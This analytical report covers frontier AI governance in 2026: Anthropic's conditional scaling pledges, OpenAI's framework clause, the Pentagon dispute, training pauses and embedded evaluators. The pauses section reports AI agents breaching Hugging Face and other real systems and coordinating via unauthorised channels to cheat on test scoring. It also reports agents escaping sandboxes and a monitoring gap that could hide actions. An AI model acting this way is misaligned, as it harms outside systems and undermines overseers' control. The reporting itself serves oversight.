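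## A weakened pledge and a refused contract, February 2026

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop work on a model whenever its safeguards were inadequate, because rivals might carry on. By that Friday it had lost a Pentagon contract because it would not give up two limits on how the military could use its models. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours. Both decisions depended on how easily a rival could take Anthropic's place.

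### From an unconditional promise to a conditional one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024 the company still described this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

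Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, splits the old promise into two parts. The first covers what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what other labs do, such as keeping its present protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The second lists what every frontier lab should do as models become more dangerous, such as making a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the measures in the second part that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

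Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In February, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
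| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good overall |
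| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and no harder for Anthropic to adopt | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is level and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | – | No delay |

The policy does not list the situation in the last row, which follows from the other three. It is also the closest to Anthropic's actual position. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in February and later drew level, so it has had no significant lead to give up. One careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

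Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem: all labs would gain if they all held back, but none gains by holding back alone. The company argues that if careful labs paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is sound if rivals would carry on regardless, but weaker if they would respond to a pause by slowing down too, as followers do in some of the formal models.

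Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other labs' models are dangerous anyway, it must say what it knows about those labs' safeguards. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. These duties give outsiders much more information but do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

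Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He gave it credit for saying so openly, which he thought better than quietly breaking the promise later or rewriting it just before a release. Other critics objected that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on what rivals did, it could have written that in 2023. Version 3.0 supports their objection, since Anthropic acknowledges there that the earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did.

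The company has updated the policy four times since. The latest version found, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 8 July 2026, keeps all three scenarios and adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic (2026) had said in April that it was always free to pause in such cases. It did so in November, when it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

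A less noticed change in July narrows the cases in which Anthropic has promised to delay. If AI tools double the speed of research but other obstacles halve it, leaving progress at its old rate, Anthropic will not count its research threshold as crossed, reasoning that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The definition matters because METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is close to the rate in February's working test, although METR measured something narrower and from a different starting point.

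### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI made its rules depend on what competitors do ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities need extra safeguards and how strong those safeguards must be. In April 2025 the company added that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

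OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders make the decisions on safeguards and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI later published a separate governance framework to show how it meets new laws in California and Europe. In it, OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

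The two companies' rules differ most when a lab doesn't know what its rival is doing. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous. Unless it is clearly ahead, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so it can proceed when it is unsure. However, Anthropic's conditions cover development as well as release, and it has to publish its reasoning at regular intervals.

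### How two conditional promises interact

A *conditional commitment* is a safety promise that binds only while rivals meet a stated condition. Suppose two labs each decide every month whether to keep or relax strict safeguards. The table shows how many points a lab earns per month.

| | Rival strict | Rival relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Own safeguards strict | 4 | 0 |
| Own safeguards relaxed | 7 | 2 |

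This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without promises both labs relax and each get 2 a month. If one lab promises to stay strict unconditionally and keeps its word, the other relaxes and earns 7 a month while the first gets nothing.

A conditional promise works better. If the first lab will stay strict only as long as the second does, the second can earn 7 points a month only until the first notices. Over a year, the second lab gets 48 points by staying strict. If it relaxes at the start and the first lab takes *m* months to notice and relax too, the second gets 7*m* + 2(12 − *m*), or 24 + 5*m*, which exceeds 48 only if *m* is greater than 4.8. When each lab makes this promise and can see within a few months what the other is doing, both have good reason to stay strict. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy works for the same reason. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable case for making its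 promise conditional, although the version it chose does not deter a rival it cannot observe.

Such promises are weak because both labs can keep them and still end up with relaxed safeguards. Once both have relaxed, each lab's behaviour releases the other from its promise, and they earn 2 a month. A mistake can be enough to cause this. If one lab wrongly concludes that its rival has relaxed its safeguards and relaxes its own, the rival will correctly observe this and may follow.

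Under rules like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, both labs can end up relaxing their safeguards even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose both are strict but neither can see the other's safeguards. Anthropic's rule binds a lab only if it has evidence that its rival is careful, so without that evidence the lab may relax. A lab with OpenAI's rule stays strict until it confirms that its rival has relaxed, and then it may relax as well. OpenAI's rule has the opposite weakness, because a rival that hides its relaxed safeguards can gain an advantage over OpenAI until OpenAI finds out.

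Real safeguards come in degrees, and OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower them in one step. If both leaders' safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a third lab released a dangerous model with safeguards of 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than that lab. The same release would free Anthropic from its second promise. A single careless follower could therefore lead both leaders to lower their safeguards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet each time a lab relaxes its safeguards, because one more dangerous system adds less risk when more are already available.

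There is no good evidence that such a slide has begun. Anthropic changed its policy after OpenAI had added its clause, but did not cite the clause as the reason. A change in Anthropic's written policy would not trigger OpenAI's clause either, because the clause requires the release of a dangerous system. The danger would arise if one company released a model that the other considered unsafe. Safeguards are much harder to compare than benchmark scores, since they include internal monitoring and security that a company has good reasons to keep confidential.

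### The Pentagon contract

The US government was using ClaudeGov, a version of Claude, when it and Anthropic began a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to DT Next, defence officials objected that private companies should not try to control how the military operates. Amodei refused to concede, and the talks collapsed on 27 February.

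On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the company's products from Pentagon contracts and from other companies' work under those contracts. President Trump told Politico that he had "fired" Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own deal a few hours after the talks ended. It claimed to have negotiated its safeguards independently, Murgia writes, and Google followed with a deal too. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI the same two limits, then the Pentagon was objecting to Anthropic more than to the limits. If OpenAI's limits were weaker, it sold the government something Anthropic had refused to sell. Outsiders would have to compare the wording of the two contracts to know which happened.

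Consumers and technology workers mostly sided with Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store in 16 countries, and within a week more than a million people a day were downloading it. OpenAI employees asked their executives whether they had given in to the government, and at least one employee left for Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's account of events dishonest.

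### One designation, two court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
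| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful, permanent injunction | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the court thought the government had acted | To punish Anthropic for its public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The Washington court accepted that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a model might cause deaths by refusing to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

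Much of the ruling concerned how Anthropic trains its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after delivery, but the majority held that the training itself could limit what the military was able to do. On this reasoning, a lab that trains its models to refuse certain tasks gives the government grounds to exclude it, even if it never tries to interfere with a model in use. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before such an exclusion, which the court treated as harmless error.

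Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion stands until any rehearing, which Morse thinks the court will probably grant because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

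Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians have filed in support of Anthropic. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A lab's opponents can therefore use its public warnings about its technology against it in court.

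### Why a close rival weakens a refusal

A lab can insist on restrictions only if its model's lead over the best unrestricted alternative is worth more to the buyer than the uses the restrictions rule out. Suppose Anthropic's model is worth 100 to the Pentagon without restrictions and 80 with them. The Pentagon does better to accept the restrictions if the best unrestricted alternative is worth 60, but it will switch if a close rival offers one worth 97.

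If the rival insisted on the same limits, its model would be worth 77, and the Pentagon would accept restrictions from one lab or the other. Each lab's refusal is therefore far more effective when the other refuses too. Safeguards present the same difficulty, and more suppliers make it worse because the buyer needs only one that will agree. If OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the military but had little effect on what the military could do.

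Signing a new supplier was much quicker than replacing the old one. The government kept using ClaudeGov after the designation, and the Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, nearly seven months after Hegseth's decision, to end all its work with Anthropic. A lab whose model is already in use has some leverage during such a period, even against a buyer with a good alternative. The designation reduces that leverage in future disputes because refusal now costs far more than the loss of one contract. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

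Refusal can also bring in business and staff, as the surge in downloads suggests. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This is part of what Anthropic calls a *race to the top*, in which good safety practice at one lab leads others to copy it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the idea appealing but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

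The Pentagon dispute provides only modest support for this theory. OpenAI's staff put pressure on their executives, and Altman expressed regret, but about the deal's timing and appearance, and OpenAI kept the contract. The surge in app downloads is also weak evidence of how many people became paying customers, because downloading an app is free.

### The two decisions compared

| | The pledge | The contract |
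|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic did | Replaced an unconditional promise to pause with conditional ones | Refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance |
| What it lost | Some trust, but no visible sales | Pentagon business and Claude's place in other companies' defence work |
| What rivals did next | No documented response | OpenAI signed a contract within hours, and Google followed |
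| What outsiders could verify | The change in wording, but not how Anthropic judges its rivals | The refusal and the penalty, but not how OpenAI's limits compare |

Both losses are hard to quantify. The two events came three days apart, so any effect of the weaker pledge on Anthropic's reputation is mixed up with the praise it received for the refusal. The designation may also have lost Anthropic business beyond the defence work. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say that whether it covers a contractor's ordinary office functions will depend on the case, and a cautious contractor might stop using Claude altogether. Even so, Anthropic's quarterly sales more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI gained a contract but lost goodwill, with no sign of lasting damage to its sales.

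As a costly signal, the refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its withholding of Claude in 2022, because the loss was public and a careless lab would have had little reason to accept it. But it is evidence about which uses of its models Anthropic will permit, and a company can turn down military work and still rush its safety tests. The new pledge has not yet been tested in a comparable way. Its conditions matter only when Anthropic has a highly capable model it could profitably release, and so far the company itself decides whether it has one.

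The refusal is also unusually well verified, because the Pentagon confirmed it in court and had no wish to make Anthropic look good. OpenAI's claim about its own safeguards hasn't been checked in this way, because the Pentagon was satisfied with the contract and had no reason to dispute the claim.

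## The training pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, both leading companies stopped some of their work. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computers without permission during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI paused some training in the summer and again in September, and dropped one major release. Anthropic paused some tests and some training. Both companies continued to sell and release models.

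### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skill. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

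OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real systems in three incidents. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner company had set up the tests wrongly. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own, from January. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent, whereas hundreds of agents had worked together in OpenAI's case.

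### What stopped and what continued

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored restricted access to these functions and let other work resume case by case. On 7 August it announced that Astra, then still in development, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI slowed work on the model until stronger safeguards were in place.

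OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not give the exact dates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a larger run stayed on hold until 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI's next pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed flaws they found.

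In late September, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame (2026).

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a fuller account of the company's pauses. Anthropic had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it had also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring). Most of this training had resumed by the time of the post, but some environments were still waiting for review.

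The table sets each pause beside the rival's releases.

| What stopped | What continued | Next major model | Rival's releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Smaller training runs, other research and products | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The same | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
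| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, about 20 September to 1 October | Sales and launches, including two cheaper GPT-6 models on 22 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Sonnet 5.5, 28 September |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, dropped in late September | Sales of existing models | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Claude Haiku 5.5, 7 October; Fable 5.2, 9 November |
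| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests, from late July until some time in August | Model development | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, for several weeks from about late July | Other training | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |

Some of these pauses could slow a lab much more than others. The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back could not have delayed the version released on 3 September. Stopping outside tests slows a model's development only if the lab waits for the results before releasing it. It also leaves outsiders knowing less about the model until the tests resume.

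### Whether the other lab slowed down

OpenAI's July disclosure probably did more than OpenAI's pause to make Anthropic careful, because it prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. There is no evidence that either company paused because the other had.

In August, OpenAI could have learned of only part of Anthropic's restraint from public information. Anthropic had said on 30 July that it had halted cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), but it did not disclose its training pause until 31 August. Earlier in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, although its own pause in higher-risk training was probably still under way or had only just ended. Anthropic may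 have meant its overall pace, but anyone reading the report would have concluded that only OpenAI had held back its training. Nolan (2026, Fortune) described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause. The two training pauses may well have overlapped, but Anthropic's could not lead OpenAI to expect restraint because Anthropic kept it private at the time.

Anthropic kept releasing and training models in September. It released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. METR found that three of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These dates are too broad to rule out a short break in training, but Anthropic clearly did not stop for the autumn.

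On 12 September Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, so critics could fairly ask why Anthropic kept training. But OpenAI was repairing a failure in its own systems, and Anthropic had reported no similar failure that month. The September pledges on outside evaluators did not require either lab to stop when the other did.

### The "real competitive cost"

In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. In late November, it wrote that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, 2026).

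OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined sales was about 37% in both the second and third quarters, so a sudden loss of customers in August or September is unlikely. These figures are weak evidence about the longer term, though, because a delay in training reduces sales only once the delayed model would have been on the market.

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October was about 19% above the annual rate implied by its third-quarter sales. Its sales had been growing by nearly half each quarter, so this increase does not look like a rush of customers from OpenAI. Usage figures would test this more directly, but OpenAI's published user count dates from March, before any of the pauses.

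Capability scores also cannot show whether the pauses set the two companies back. The pauses together lasted 25 days, which at the usual pace of progress amounts to about one point on Epoch AI's index, well within its margin of error. Between early September and late November, OpenAI's best model rose by seven or eight points, more than twice the usual trend. Anthropic's best model rose by nine or ten, which eliminated OpenAI's small lead. Google gained on both companies that autumn, by much more than a pause of a few weeks could explain.

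The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026). But the count does not measure the size or usefulness of the experiments. Researchers who could not start a large run may have started more small ones instead.

Some of the costs can be estimated:

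- **Investigating the July attack.** Experts told Fortune that the computing for this probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is only about three hours of OpenAI's revenue.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI puts the extra computing at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and does not plan to charge customers for it. If OpenAI has a fixed amount of computing power for this work, it can do about 17% less of it. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing two months of monitored work, which is more than both pauses together. The loss to the company as a whole is smaller, because not all of its computing needs monitoring.
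- **Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI had no new flagship for about seven more weeks. If a new flagship would have raised sales by 5%, the delay lost it roughly $270 million at third-quarter revenue levels. The 5% is only an illustration.

Altman has also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing to 2027, saying that listing now would be inadvisable because of concerns about the safety of more advanced systems. Anthropic listed in November and can already raise money from public investors, an advantage that might be worth more than a few weeks of training. But OpenAI's losses were larger than its revenue, which would be another good reason to wait, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole delay to safety concerns.

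OpenAI's claim is plausible, especially for the dropped release, but the published figures cannot confirm it. They also leave out any losses the pauses may have prevented. During the September pause, OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. Another attack on an outside company could have set OpenAI's training back by more than 11 days.

### What prompted the pauses

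OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration about the delay, which suggests that no regulator had ordered it.

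An internal rule is weaker than an outside one because the lab decides when it applies. OpenAI could have avoided a delay by judging Astra less dangerous, but it did not do so. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically over cybersecurity. But OpenAI itself also decided, less than four weeks later, that the safeguards were good enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time.

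The September pause followed another incident, while the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra followed poor test results. Anthropic attributed its summer pauses to the incidents and did not cite its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason. Neither company mentioned a customer demand in its account of the summer pauses.

A pause after a public incident is weak evidence that a lab is careful, because a careless lab would also want to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers and keep regulators away. A pause without an incident is harder to explain by those motives.

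Suppose that half of all labs are careful. After a public incident, 95% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones pause. Without an incident, 30% of careful labs and 3% of careless ones pause. These invented figures give the following chances that a lab is careful.

| | If it pauses | If it does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| After a public incident | 54% | 20% |
| Without an incident | 91% | 42% |

In this example, pausing after an incident barely improves a lab's reputation, but failing to pause seriously damages it. The summer pauses therefore show little more than that neither lab ignored a serious problem.

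Both companies also say they held back before any of these incidents became public. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month and stayed ahead on public capability scores until June.

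In a smaller case, OpenAI paused access to a model designed to work for long periods after it behaved, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

These cases are better evidence of care than the summer pauses, but weaker evidence than the 91% in the table. Both companies had already seen warning signs, and they published their accounts months later, when they had good reason to look responsible. Repairing faulty practice tasks also makes a model better, so even a careless lab might do it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, so the freeze caused no obvious gap in its releases.

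OpenAI gave up something more visible when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and no outside attack by that model forced the decision. But OpenAI made the decision within days of the September escape, when releasing a model with poor safety results would also have been unusually risky for the business.

### What outside investigators confirmed

Outside investigators have confirmed much more about the July attack than about the pauses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning. They could confirm how the agents behaved and cooperated from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix the problems.

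OpenAI has separately acknowledged that since May agents had used unauthorised message boards in training, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either point or check how much training OpenAI paused.

Outsiders had also not confirmed OpenAI's repairs by late October. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

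Anthropic's pauses are no better verified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR had far more access for its later study of Anthropic's research pace, which is the source of the dates when the three internal models finished training.

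Anthropic has also agreed to an initial eight-week METR investigation of its four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The company found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now says that the models ignored evidence that they were attacking real systems and pursued their tasks recklessly.

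## Matching pledges and outside evaluators, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after a summer of pauses that outsiders could barely check, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab let independent assessors work inside it. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements with assessors, but the terms differed between the two companies and from what Amodei and Altman had promised.

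### Three steps, one of them taken alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly the summer. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a personal worry and gave no calculation.

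Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three steps:

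1. Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. They check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
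3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic adopted the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other labs. The step is meant to make later promises checkable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators can see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic gave up some privacy, but the step doesn't slow any lab down, which is consistent with the policy the company adopted in February of slowing down only under certain conditions.

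Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea. He added, "We will do the same," according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, who had said in January that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor joined, was also supportive. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

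Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the general aim and the first step, and Musk named no policy at all. Altman's promise came without terms or a date, so nothing yet bound him to keep it. Anthropic's promise was only slightly firmer, since Anthropic hadn't yet agreed terms with its evaluators either.

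### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei explains why one lab's example might spread with a theory he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he describes three ways a careful lab can improve the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them. Its good practices attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match those practices. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the technology.

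His main example is recruits who tell a rival why they turned it down, but he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because no one has to coordinate it. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he gives no case in which a rival confirmed that recruits had changed its policy.

Amodei acknowledges that the theory has a drawback. He writes that a leading company can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that a company in second place can also pull others upward, though less powerfully. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its attempt to balance the two effects, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

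In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, Anthropic induces other labs to do the same. He also considers Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate", so rivals that copied them perfectly would still take too much risk. Amodei concedes that a lab can set an example from second place, which gives it less reason to be first.

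The disagreement is about which of two effects is larger. Suppose a careful leader's example cuts the risk from every lab by 20%, but its presence at the front also speeds up the field and raises that risk. Overall risk falls only if the increase is below 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic has certainly had some influence on its rivals' speed, as OpenAI's turn to coding tools in late 2025 showed.

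The September pledge is the quickest example of copying so far, and it partly supports Mowshowitz's objection. When Altman matched it, Anthropic's best model was level with OpenAI's or slightly behind. Anthropic needed to be a serious rival for its promise to put pressure on OpenAI, but it didn't need to be ahead. The other half of the objection, that the copied practice may fall short, depends on what the evaluators received.

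### Who the evaluators are

METR had some access to both companies before the pledges. Since October 2025, METR has listed seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety work and three of OpenAI's, not counting the Hugging Face investigation. METR staff had also been working inside Anthropic since August, so Anthropic's pledge partly extended what it was already doing.

Anthropic announced its arrangements for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. An evaluator at the lowest level investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. An evaluator at the middle level receives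 more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level, which has similar publication rights and much wider access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, a month after Anthropic's announcement and two months after Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the four good choices and details each agreement.

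| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Less than METR |
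| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms on redaction |
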